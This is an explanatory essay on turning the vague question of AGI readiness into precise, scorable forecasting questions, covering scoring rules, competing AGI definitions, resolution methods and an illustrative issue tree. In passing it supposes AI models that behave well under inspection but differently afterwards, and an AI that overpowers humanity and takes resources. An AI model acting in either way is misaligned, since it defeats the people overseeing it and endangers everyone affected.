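# Breaking large, vague questions such as AGI readiness into forecastable sub-questions

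## Why the largest questions are hard to forecast

Probabilistic forecasting means assigning probabilities to claims about the future, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, and later checking them against what happened. Since 2011, large tournaments have applied it to geopolitics and economics, and their best participants have done well, mostly on narrow questions that were resolved soon. Governments, companies and research funders often have much broader questions, such as whether the world will be ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, though definitions differ a good deal. Several methods now exist for breaking such a broad question into smaller ones, collecting forecasts on those, and combining the results.

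The question "Will we be ready for AGI in 2030?" has no answer that anyone can look up once 2030 is over. Two people might agree on every fact about that year, including which laws were in force and what the models could do, and still disagree about whether "we" had been "ready". A forecaster who had said 20% and another who had said 90% could both claim to have been right. Forecasts are easier to check for a question such as "Will this model score above 80% on this benchmark by 30 June?" A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, so on 1 July anyone can look up the model's score and see which forecasters were closer.

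Strictly, a forecasting question is a question about the future with a deadline and a stated rule for deciding the answer. Forecasters call that rule the resolution criteria, and it normally names the person or source that will decide the answer. Even the benchmark question needs more detailed criteria than it seems to. They must state which version of the test counts, how many attempts the model gets, whether it may use outside tools, whether the developer's own figure suffices, and what happens if nobody runs the test before July. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) requires each question to be specific and falsifiable. Turning a loose idea into such a question is called operationalisation, and most of the work is settling details like these.

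### How forecasts earn a score

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the model clears the mark. The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a forecast $q$ the score is $(1-q)^2$ if the event happens and $q^2$ if it does not. At $q = 0.8$ that comes to 0.04 if the model succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. Low scores are good, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time. (Some tournaments add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles all these figures.)

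The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With a minus sign in front, so that lower is again better, the 80% forecast scores $-\ln 0.8 = 0.22$ if the model succeeds and $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$ if it fails, while the 50% forecast scores 0.69 either way. The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most at the extremes. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 1, which is bad but can be diluted by later successes. The logarithmic score for the same mistake is infinite. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, compared the harshest rules to capital punishment, because a forecaster cannot recover from a wrong answer given with certainty.

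Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If someone believes an event is 80% likely, reporting 80% gives an expected Brier score of $0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.16$. Exaggerating to 100% or hedging to 60% worsens it to 0.20.

A single score is very weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, however, because events with an 80% chance fail to happen one time in five. Judging skill takes many questions with known answers. Philip Tetlock distinguished two qualities that such a record can reveal. Calibration means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and discrimination means that events that happen get much higher probabilities than events that don't. A forecaster who only ever says 60% or 40% can be perfectly calibrated but nearly useless, with an average Brier score of 0.24, compared with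 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. The Good Judgment Project, the team that Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led in the American intelligence community's tournaments of 2011 to 2015, had answers to more than 500 questions, whereas readiness for AGI would provide one at most.

### The clairvoyant's test

Decision analysts faced the wording problem long before the tournaments. In the 1970s a group at the Stanford Research Institute interviewed experts to turn their judgement into probabilities, a procedure described in *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël von Holstein, 1975). The interview is wasted if analyst and expert have different quantities in mind. To prevent this, the group asked whether a clairvoyant could reveal the value of the quantity by giving a single number, without asking for clarification. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël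 von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) includes this test.

Their example, the price of wheat in 1980, fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask how much wheat, what kind, on which day, at which exchange, and whether the price was for buying or selling. They replaced it with the closing price of 10,000 bushels on 30 June 1980 at the Chicago Commodity Exchange. This still omits the kind of wheat, which was on their own list, and suggests how easy it is to miss a detail.

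Under what the decision analyst Ronald Howard called the clarity test, a question is clear if a clairvoyant could answer it. Howard (1988), in *Decision Analysis*, wrote that the test was meant to make sure people know what they are talking about, whatever they then say about it. His clairvoyant had access to all future newspapers and instrument readings. In later teaching, he gave the clairvoyant perfect knowledge of every event and measurable quantity but no judgement. The AGI readiness question fails on that last condition, because someone who had read every newspaper of 2030 would still need a definition of "ready".

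Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, give an everyday example in which "Will I fall in love?" fails the test and "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes. *‘Operationalizable’ questions*, a guide for people who propose questions, applies the test to harder cases, such as whether the United States will decline as a world power and whether an AI will show a goal that humans did not give it.

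Even when a question passes the test, people may not answer it as written. Tetlock recalled a tournament question on whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium in the remains of Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader. Some forecasters instead answered the question "Did Israel kill Arafat?" The better ones noticed that polonium could have got there in several ways, and they gave higher probabilities. The investigators did find evidence of polonium.

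### Vague, late and bundled

The AGI readiness question is vague, its answer comes too late for anyone to learn from it, and it combines many separate things. People often conflate these problems, although the remedies differ. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020), a brief from a Georgetown University think tank, does separate two problems with its own scenarios of the future: they were three to seven years away, and nobody could observe them directly.

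The only difficulty with the question "Will I fall in love this month?" is that it is vague, since it covers a short period and one thing in one person's life. Better wording or a named judge would help, but foresight would not. Tetlock described using a judge for a question about Russian foreign policy, by asking whether a panel of experts will conclude at the end of 2016 that Russia has become more aggressive than it was in 2015. Nobody then has to define "aggressive", because the panel's verdict settles the answer. The drawback is that forecasters are predicting the opinions of a panel, whose members may share a blind spot.

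A question can also be clearly defined but resolve too late. An example is "Will Japan's official statistics put its population below 80 million on 1 October 2075?" A clairvoyant could answer this immediately, because the quantity is a plain count. But the forecasters will have retired or died before their forecasts can be scored, and anyone who needed the number for planning will already have made their plans.

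How fast accuracy falls as the forecast horizon lengthens is not fully settled. Scoblic and Tetlock wrote that even the best forecasters become hard to tell from random guessers three to five years out. Yet according to *Long range subjective probability* (2016), Tetlock's earlier study of political experts had no data bearing directly on whether forecasting beyond that range is futile. Accuracy did fall with distance in that study, at a rate that varied with the region, the period and the thing being forecast. A few small side exercises involved forecasts 10, 25, 50 and even 100 years ahead, and the longest of those come due in 2097. The tournaments add evidence only at short range. Tetlock reported that superforecasters, the participants with the best records, did about as well 400 days ahead as ordinary participants did 80 days ahead. It seems fair to conclude that nobody has shown much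 skill at five years, but not that such skill is impossible.

A question can be precise and still bundle several quantities together, such as whether a country's economic output will grow by more than 2% next quarter. A statistical office publishes the figure soon afterwards under fixed rules, but growth adds up household spending, investment, government purchases and trade, and a "yes" leaves open which of them moved. Bundling also makes forecasting harder. Staël von Holstein and Matheson warned that people find it hard to combine several uncertain quantities in their heads, and they advised splitting them up. Suppose AGI readiness required five conditions, each with an 80% chance. If the conditions were independent, the chance of meeting all five would be $0.8^5$, or about 33%, which is lower than most people would guess when each condition sounds likely. If either all five were met or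 none were, the chance would be 80%.

Fixing one of these difficulties leaves the others in place. Someone could define "ready" as having ten listed laws and safeguards in force on 31 December 2030. A clairvoyant could then answer the question without asking what it meant, but it would still lump ten things together, and the answer would still come after the time for preparing had passed. That timing matters more here than how far away the date is. The year 2030 is not far off, but a verdict on readiness that comes only when AGI does is too late to help anyone prepare.

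### Rigour against relevance

A tournament organiser can avoid all three difficulties by choosing questions that don't have them, but those questions are usually less relevant. Tetlock calls a question rigorous if people can settle it with complete clarity within a set time, and relevant if it bears on a debate policymakers care about. For example, policymakers want to know whether the Eurozone is stable, while an organiser can ask about Spanish bond yields. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017) wrote in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* that the specificity that makes a question resolvable rules out the "big" questions. Critics have compared tournaments to the drunkard who looks for his keys under the lamp post because the light is better there.

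Replying to criticism from Nassim Taleb and others, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explained that the research programme set out to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgements, which required questions with quick answers. Its successes therefore concern short-term, sharply worded questions. Scoblic and Tetlock wrote that the top forecasters scored 30% better than CIA analysts with access to classified information. This appears to be the figure Tetlock had earlier traced to a Washington Post column, based on classified sources, about a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies. It is impressive if taken at face value, but it too concerns short-term, sharply worded questions.

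This trade-off usually holds, but it has exceptions. The question of whether Osama bin Laden was in a particular compound in Abbottabad in May 2011 was narrow, quick to settle and extremely important. But strategy rarely depends on a single fact like that. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) pointed out that the most policy-relevant questions may take decades to resolve. They recommended a mix of questions, some rigorous but of doubtful relevance and others relevant but less rigorous. For the slow questions, they proposed asking teams of proven forecasters to predict the median forecast of another such team. The teams can then be scored within days, but those scores are useful only if agreement among good forecasters is a guide to the truth.

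### Clusters of small questions

Tetlock's main remedy is the question cluster, a set of short-term questions that each bear a little on the same large one. To find out whether China is becoming more aggressive, Tetlock suggested asking about clashes around contested islands, fishing rights, drone sales and defence spending, among other things. No single answer would settle the larger question, but if most of the forecasts move in the same direction, people should revise their view of it.

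Scoblic and Tetlock applied the idea to four RAND Corporation scenarios for China in 2050, labelled triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. Their questions for the triumphant scenario included whether China would control Itu Aba, an island that Taiwan holds, on 31 December 2020, whether Chinese growth would exceed 10% in 2023, and when China's international broadcaster would overtake Voice of America among African audiences. If the forecast probability of China controlling the island rose from 10% to 20%, that would be useful to the US Navy, whatever it meant for 2050. The main advantage Scoblic and Tetlock claimed over the older practice of watching for warning signs is that a forecast can change before the event occurs.

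They also wanted questions that could disprove a scenario, and enough variety that no single signpost would count too heavily. Karger and colleagues state the selection rule more exactly, saying that each item should correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and weakly with the other items. The growth question shows why this rule is hard to meet. Growth above 10% would have been strong evidence for a triumphant China, but growth below 10% fits all four scenarios, so forecasters would learn almost nothing from the more likely answer.

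The political scientist Margaret Levi raised a more basic worry from the audience in 2015. She said that each event in a cluster might have its own local cause, and that the events together might not show that a country had become more aggressive. Tetlock conceded this, saying that a cluster can strengthen one side of a debate but doesn't prove the outcome. He also said that no one had yet built clusters systematically on a large scale, and the 2020 article argued for them without reporting a test. Later methods, such as issue trees and weighted indexes, are largely attempts to specify how much each small answer should count toward the larger question.

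Conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is true, can show how much a sub-question matters to a larger question. The Stanford manual gives the example of forecasting a new product's sales when a competitor may or may not launch something similar. Let $S$ be "sales exceed the target" and $c$ be "the competitor launches". With invented numbers, a forecaster might put $P(S|c)$, the probability of $S$ given $c$, at 30%, and the probability of $S$ without a launch at 70%. If the chance of a launch is 25%, the overall forecast is $0.25 \times 0.30 + 0.75 \times 0.70 = 0.60$. News of a launch would halve the forecast from 60% to 30%, so the launch is well worth its own question. If both conditional probabilities were 60%, news of a launch would not change the forecast. These probabilities describe what a person should believe on learning that $c$ is true, which can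 differ from what would happen if someone caused $c$. They also require $S$ to have a definite meaning. If $S$ were "we are ready for AGI", two experts could give different conditional probabilities simply because they define readiness differently.

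## What "AGI" and "ready" could mean

People have often defined AGI and then asked outright when it will arrive, but their dates are decades apart. Others make claims about AGI without defining it. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that he had offered no evidence and no definition. They were talking about OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. A month later the investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report predicted "AGI 2027", also without a definition. Benaich scores his own predictions every year, and Lee (2026) asked in a Korean essay, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, what criteria he would use for this one.

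### Three definitions and their dates

Two of the best-known definitions come from questions that have been open since 2020 on the forecasting platform Metaculus, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and the stricter *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The weaker one was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, so the same test has stood for both AGI and something less. To meet the weaker definition, a single system must pass a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. It must also score 90% on puzzles about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and explore all 24 rooms of an old Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, after less than 100 hours of play. The system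 has to be "unified", so that it could, for example, explain its exam answers. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it.

Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces some of the stricter question's criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that uses text, images and audio, with judges who actively try to unmask it. It must also be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, average at least 90% on a large collection of questions from many fields, and do well on programming problems at the first attempt.

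The third definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI specialists and superforecasters who answer regular surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel agree that it exists. A footnote describes the same milestone as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which sets a higher standard on each task but drops the requirement to cover every occupation.

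These definitions can't be ranked from easiest to hardest. A system could do every office job very well but fail to build the Ferrari, or it could build the Ferrari but be far too expensive to replace an accountant. The median dates were as follows.

| Milestone | August 2025 | Spring or June 2026 | Late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | April 2027 | June 2028 | September 2027 |
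| First general AI system | July 2032 | February 2033 | November 2030 |
| AGI as LEAP defines it (experts) | – | 2050 | – |

Part of the twenty-year gap between the last two rows comes from when people answered rather than from the definitions. The institute ran its survey between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and in June the Metaculus median for its stricter question was still February 2033. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog reported the same figure on 4 September, so the fall to November 2030 seems to have taken less than two months. Compared at roughly the same time, the two dates were 17 years apart.

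Conditioning also affects the gap, which widens when both sets of dates are made unconditional. The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Under the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% around 2057. This is rough, because the median answers to two separate questions don't combine exactly. The Metaculus dates need almost no such adjustment, since in August 2025 forecasters gave only a 1.4% chance that the general system would come after 2199.

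The remaining differences are in who was asked and which definition was used. On LEAP's definition, the superforecasters' median was 2047, only three years before the experts'. The choice of people mattered more when the survey asked when AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The superforecasters said 2028, the experts 2030 and members of the public 2037. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also found that disagreement between experts made up about half of all the variation in their forecasts.

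The definitions can matter at least as much. The same experts who gave 2030 for the eight-hour software tasks gave 2050 for AGI. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the research project AI Impacts asked some of them when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although occupations are made of tasks and the dates should be close. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the two sets of answers, which uses more of the data but produces a date for an event that nobody was asked about.

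On this evidence, differing definitions probably account for most of the gap between Metaculus and the panel. How much they account for is still a guess, because nobody seems to have asked the Metaculus crowd about LEAP's definition or the panel about the Ferrari task.

### A score that depends on the set-up

A forecasting question about a single test score can still be ambiguous. Suppose the question had been "Will any AI model score above 80% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026?" ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reports two best scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. Only the second is above 80%, so the answer depends on which score counts.

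The difference lies almost entirely in the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also kept the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations so that they still fit. With reasoning effort set to "high", Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%, respectively.

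A question writer could have anticipated this, because OpenAI had already published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) in July, about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many reports in September still compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this comparison.

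Both scores are valid. The Standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and the adapter gives a better idea of what the model can do with the tools its maker built for it. Anyone writing a forecasting question has to specify which score counts. A high score on either would not settle whether Astra is AGI. ARC Prize, which does not claim that Astra is AGI, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and said at the test's launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system had reached it.

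### Ready for what, and who is "we"?

"Ready" is harder to define than "AGI", partly because it depends on what "AGI" means. Little preparation is needed for a system that can pass an exam and play an Atari game, but a great deal is needed for one that outperforms most professionals at every desk job, at a price many employers could pay, and even more if a dozen companies release such systems in the same year.

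Whoever writes the question also has to define "we" and "ready". An AI company may be ready when its government isn't, and a rich country may be ready when its neighbours have no one who can test a model. "Ready" could mean that serious harm is unlikely, or that the world has taken every reasonable precaution. It could also mean only that the world is better prepared than it was for the last pandemic, in which case someone could answer "yes" and still expect a disaster.

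Readiness could also mean how prepared the world is before AGI arrives or how well people cope afterwards. Beforehand, one can count laws, trained inspectors and emergency drills, but only guess whether they will be enough. Afterwards, one can look at results, such as employment. In a Metaculus group of questions about the world five years after AGI, the median forecast for the share of Americans in work is 39.7%, down from roughly 60% in 2025. Only 28 people had answered, and the middle half of the forecast runs from 17.7% to 55.6%. Results are also an unreliable measure of readiness because they depend partly on luck. If the first AGI happened to be easy to control, an unprepared world might come through well, while a well-prepared one might still suffer a catastrophe if it were unlucky.

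The word has at least four readings that people could reasonably have in mind:

- Technical safeguards: developers can tell what their systems are able and inclined to do, and can keep them within set limits.
- Law and oversight: someone outside the companies has the legal power, the access and the staff to inspect these systems and stop their use.
- Capacity to respond to incidents: when something goes wrong, the right people find out quickly, contain it and get essential services running again.
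- Economic and social adjustment: people whose work disappears have an income and something to move on to, and schools, courts and elections keep working.

A country could pass a strict licensing law and hire a thousand inspectors to check every model before release. If the models behaved well under inspection but differently afterwards, and no known test could reveal this, the country would be ready on law and oversight but not on technical safeguards.

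In another country, the engineers have solved that problem. Its AI systems do what their operators ask and stop when told to, so nobody needs the emergency plans. But within three years, companies have replaced half of their office staff, while unemployment benefit still runs out after six months and the tax system depends on wages. An engineer there would call the country ready, but a labour minister would not.

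Any definition has to choose among these readings or combine them. The AGI readiness index described later uses eight forecasting questions to combine several, which raises the problem of how to weight them.

### Yes when it should be no, and the reverse

Unlike vague criteria, exact criteria can produce an official answer that doesn't match what the people asking had in mind. The question may resolve "yes" when the event they cared about hasn't happened (a false positive resolution) or "no" when it has (a false negative resolution).

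In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave an 85% chance that the United States would pass legislation requiring cybersecurity around AI models before 2030. A one-page requirement with no penalties and no enforcement agency might well resolve the question "yes", which would be a false positive for anyone using it as a sign of readiness. Some people expect Metaculus' stricter AGI question to produce a false positive too. The play-money Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76%, meaning that the system that settles the Metaculus question would probably fall short of what the market's creator would call AGI. Very little was bet, so the figure is little more than a few people's opinion.

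A single awkward clause can cause a false negative. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one person explained a bet on "no" by citing Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement of a unified system. An AI could do original research and still fail to qualify because no company had tested it on the game. A false negative is also possible if a question defines transformative AI by very fast growth in economic output. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a set of estimates by a forecasting group, noted that output could collapse if AI overpowered humanity and took the resources for itself. The question would then resolve "no" in the case that worried people most. The commenter preferred to ask when world energy use would first exceed 130% of its level in every previous year, since machines need energy whoever is in charge.

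A little arithmetic gives an idea of the damage. Let $E$ be the event people care about and $Y$ a "yes" under the written criteria. Then

$$P(Y) = P(Y|E)\,P(E) + P(Y|\text{not }E)\,P(\text{not }E).$$

Suppose a question's criteria give a "yes" 70% of the time when the event $E$ has happened and 20% of the time when it hasn't. A forecaster who believes that $E$ is 30% likely should answer $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.35$. That is close to 30%, but 14 of the 35 points come from false positives, so a "yes" would raise the chance that $E$ had happened only to 60%. Another forecaster, who thinks $E$ is 60% likely, should answer 50%. The two differ by 30 points on the event but only 15 on the question, so a poor definition can make people seem to agree more than they do.

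### Leaving the verdict to people

Written criteria can fail in ways nobody foresaw, and one solution is to have people judge the outcome when the question is due to resolve. Some forecasting researchers have proposed a standing "resolution council" to do this. It would give its best estimate of quantities that no statistical office publishes, such as the share of 2023's work that machines have taken over by 2035. Both Metaculus questions already rely on something similar for hard cases. A council can ignore technicalities, so it would not call a country ready because of a law that nobody enforces.

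Its main weakness is that forecasters end up predicting the judges' opinions, as already noted for Tetlock's panel on Russia, and here the judges may not have been appointed yet. AGI also raises a conflict of interest, because many of the people who know the most about it work for companies that would profit from an announcement that it had been achieved. In the Manifold market on weak AGI, another user refused to bet because "industry experts" would decide the result, and the user considered them biased.

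A survey spreads the decision over many people, which makes any one person's bias less important. In LEAP's AGI question, the panel's majority decides. But the institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year project, while the median forecast is for 2050. Somebody would have to keep the panel going for decades and choose new members, and whoever chose them would have considerable influence over the year in which AGI is declared to have arrived.

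Surveys also make it easy to confuse a share of votes with a probability. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert could give that answer because they were certain that about a quarter of the panel would vote for "rapid" and the rest for something slower, in which case they see no chance of a majority for "rapid". Another expert could give the same answer because they saw a 23% chance of a leap so obvious that the whole panel would vote for "rapid", and expected no votes for it otherwise. The institute changed its wording after critics pointed this out. The 2026 AGI question avoids the problem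 by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

Reciprocal scoring, the method mentioned earlier that Karger and colleagues set out in 2021, doesn't need a verdict. Each of two groups of good forecasters predicts the other's median. If one group reports $a$ and the other's median is $b$, the first group's penalty might be $(a-b)^2$, which is smallest on average when $a$ is the value the group expects $b$ to have. Each group should reason that the other is competent, has seen the same evidence and will therefore end up near the truth, so its own best estimate of the truth is also its best guess at the other's median. In a test on questions with known answers, people scored this way were about as accurate as people scored on the outcomes.

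The weakness is that a forecaster who has good private reasons for 80% but expects the other group to say 30% does best by saying 30%. The scoring also doesn't penalize mistakes that both groups share. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. Two teams of superforecasters predicting each other's forecasts over that period could have earned excellent scores even though both underestimated progress.

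Reciprocal scoring solves the timing problem for the readiness question but doesn't make the question less vague. Two teams could both report 40% for "Will we be ready for AGI?" because each guessed that the other would think mainly about safeguards. The 40% would then be a forecast about safeguards, but readers wouldn't know that.

### Do forecasters read the criteria?

Careful wording is wasted if forecasters answer a question's title rather than its resolution criteria. Critics of the Metaculus AGI dates have long suspected that they do, and that a forecast about exams and a model car is partly a forecast about whatever "AGI" brings to mind. The polonium question about Arafat shows that this can happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* makes the opposite complaint, that prediction markets and Metaculus constantly trip people up over resolution criteria, which would be impossible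 if only the spirit of a question counted.

There is some evidence that people do read the details. One example is the bet against weak AGI because of an Atari game. Another is the forecast for that question in late October 2026, which gave a 25% chance of a date before 23 September, even though that day had already passed. The rules allow a past date because the official date is the day a qualifying system first becomes public, even if the judges rule on it later. Forecasters seem to have allowed for the possibility that such a system already existed but nobody had yet run it through the four tests.

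In the survey about tasks and occupations, the researchers' answers differed by almost seventy years depending on the wording, though two descriptions of nearly the same thing should have produced similar dates. The researchers were certainly responding to the wording, but people can do that without working out what the words imply. A simple check would be to ask each forecaster for two probabilities, one that the question will resolve "yes" and one that they themselves would say the event had happened. If the two were far apart, the question's writers would know to revise it before anyone relied on the answer.

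## Issue trees: drivers and signals

AGI readiness covers safeguards, laws, emergency plans and jobs. That is too much for one forecasting question, but forecasters can work on each separately. An issue tree is a diagram that splits an ultimate question into smaller issues, then splits those until every branch ends in something a forecaster can estimate with a number. Cultivate Labs, a forecasting software company, developed the version that RAND's forecasters use.

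The RAND Forecasting Initiative distinguishes four levels. The top level is the strategic question, its term for the ultimate question. Drivers are factors that directly influence the outcome of that question. Sub-drivers are narrower elements that "make up and influence" a driver, and are optional in a small tree. Signals are specific metrics or events that show which way a driver or sub-driver is heading. For AGI readiness, law and oversight could be a driver, the regulator's legal powers a sub-driver, and a new licensing law a signal. Someone then has to turn the signal into a specific forecasting question.

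Once the forecasts are in, they must be combined, a step called recomposition. At RAND, managers, data analysts and subject experts advise on how the forecasts interact, and the result may be a dashboard, a written summary or an index.

The method comes from the structured analytic techniques of American intelligence, which require analysts to write down their reasoning so that colleagues can challenge it. Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson wrote a well-known handbook, *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*. Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman's *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* describes a RAND and Metaculus method that starts from scenarios, and cites the handbook for the split into drivers, sub-drivers and signals. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) argue in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* that forecasting should add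 to these techniques rather than replace them, chiefly by making analysts' uncertainty explicit.

Management consultants draw similar trees. Every branch is an issue or question that may break down further, according to *The McKinsey Mind*, as quoted in StrategyU's *Issue tree*. Consulting teams often draw the tree in the first weeks of a project, partly so they can divide up the branches. Some then turn the most important end points into hypotheses. According to Think Insights' *Problem Structuring & Hypothesis-Driven Consulting Playbook (Issue Trees, MECE)*, each hypothesis states a specific answer and the evidence that would prove or disprove it. An end point in a forecasting tree is much like one of these hypotheses, with a probability and a date attached.

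### Parts, causes and evidence

The same kind of line between two boxes on an issue tree can mean that the lower one is part of the upper one, a cause of it, or only evidence for it. RAND's definitions also mix these meanings. Drivers "influence" the strategic question, sub-drivers both make up a driver and influence it, and signals only show its state.

Suppose "ready on law and oversight" means, among other things, that a public body has the legal power to stop the release of a dangerous model. That power is then part of readiness, so a country without it isn't ready in this sense, however good its inspectors are. A bigger budget for inspectors is a cause, because it makes good oversight more likely, though a government could waste the money. A successful emergency drill is evidence that a country could cope with a real incident.

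You can tell whether a lower box is a part, a cause or only evidence of the box above it by imagining that someone changes only the lower box. If it is a part, the upper box changes at once, by definition. If it is a cause, the upper box may change later. If it is only evidence, the upper box stays the same. For example, a minister who changed a drill report from "failed" to "passed" would improve the signal without making the country any better prepared.

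The difference matters most when people combine the forecasts. Say there is a 40% chance that the emergency services could contain a serious AI incident. If they could, they would pass a realistic drill 90% of the time, and if they couldn't, they would still pass 30% of the time. The chance of a pass is then

$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.54.$$

Passing the drill would raise the probability of readiness from 40% to $0.36/0.54$, or 67%, and failing would lower it to $0.04/0.46$, or 9%. Until the drill takes place, the probability stays at 40%. Someone who mistook the drill for a second requirement for readiness might multiply 40% by 54% and report 22%.

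When one signal drives another, an analyst can count the same change more than once. If the government doubles a testing institute's budget, and the institute then hires more inspectors, who examine more models, three signals have improved because of one decision. An analyst who gives a point for each signal will count that decision three times. The same problem arises in a small tree in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about using crowdsourced forecasting to “augment collective intelligence”*, by ARLIS, a security research laboratory at the University of Maryland. The tree splits the effect of green trends on an oil and gas firm into unfavourable regulation, shifting energy production and rising use of electric vehicles. A ban on new petrol cars would belong under the first heading and, because it would put more electric vehicles on the road, also under the third. ARLIS says that recombining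 the forecasts shows how likely each factor is and, ultimately, how the whole issue will turn out, but it gives no rule for handling an event that falls under two headings.

Good Judgment's *Inside a Superforecaster's Toolbox* recommends estimating each sub-question independently before combining the estimates. This is a sensible way to stop one guess from influencing the next, but it doesn't make the events independent.

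A helpful cause can even look harmful in a forecast. Countries may pass emergency AI laws mainly after a disaster exposes how badly prepared they are. Forecasters could then reasonably think that a country with such a law is less ready than one without it, while also believing that the law helps. *Forecasting the way I think about it* raises this problem for policies in general, and argues that asking forecasters to hold everything else equal doesn't really solve it, because nobody can score a forecast about a world in which only the policy changed.

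### A tree for AGI readiness

The invented example below starts with the question "Will the United Kingdom be ready for AGI at the end of 2030?", which names a country to make clear who "we" are. If "ready" means ready in all four of the senses set out earlier, those senses can serve as the main branches. RAND would call them drivers, although under this definition they are parts of readiness. The tree splits law and oversight into two sub-drivers and gives every end point a signal and a question. Its thresholds are illustrative, and anyone building a real tree would set them after looking up the current figures.

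| Branch | Signal | Link to the branch | Forecasting question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safeguards | How well a model's safeguards withstand expert attack | Evidence | Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, will the government's AI Security Institute report on its website that its testers spent at least 100 hours trying to get round one model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons, and failed? |
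| Law and oversight: legal powers | A law that lets a public body stop a release | Part | According to the government's online record of legislation, will an Act in force on 31 December 2028 give a public body the power to forbid the release of a general-purpose AI model on safety grounds? |
| Law and oversight: staff | The size of the institute's workforce | Cause | Will the AI Security Institute have at least 400 full-time staff on 31 March 2028, according to the government's reply to a freedom of information request? |
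| Response to incidents | Performance in a national emergency exercise | Evidence | Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, will the government publish a report on an exercise in which an AI system disables an essential service, at least three departments and one AI company take part, and the participants restore the service within 72 hours of simulated time? |
| Economic and social adjustment | How long unemployment benefit lasts | Part | On 31 December 2028, will the Department for Work and Pensions' rules let someone who has lost a full-time job after five years of contributions draw contribution-based unemployment benefit for more than 26 weeks? |

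The question about the emergency exercise is long because shorter versions are too vague to resolve. For example, "Will the UK rehearse properly for an AI emergency?" has no deadline, and even a clairvoyant could not answer it without knowing what "properly" means.

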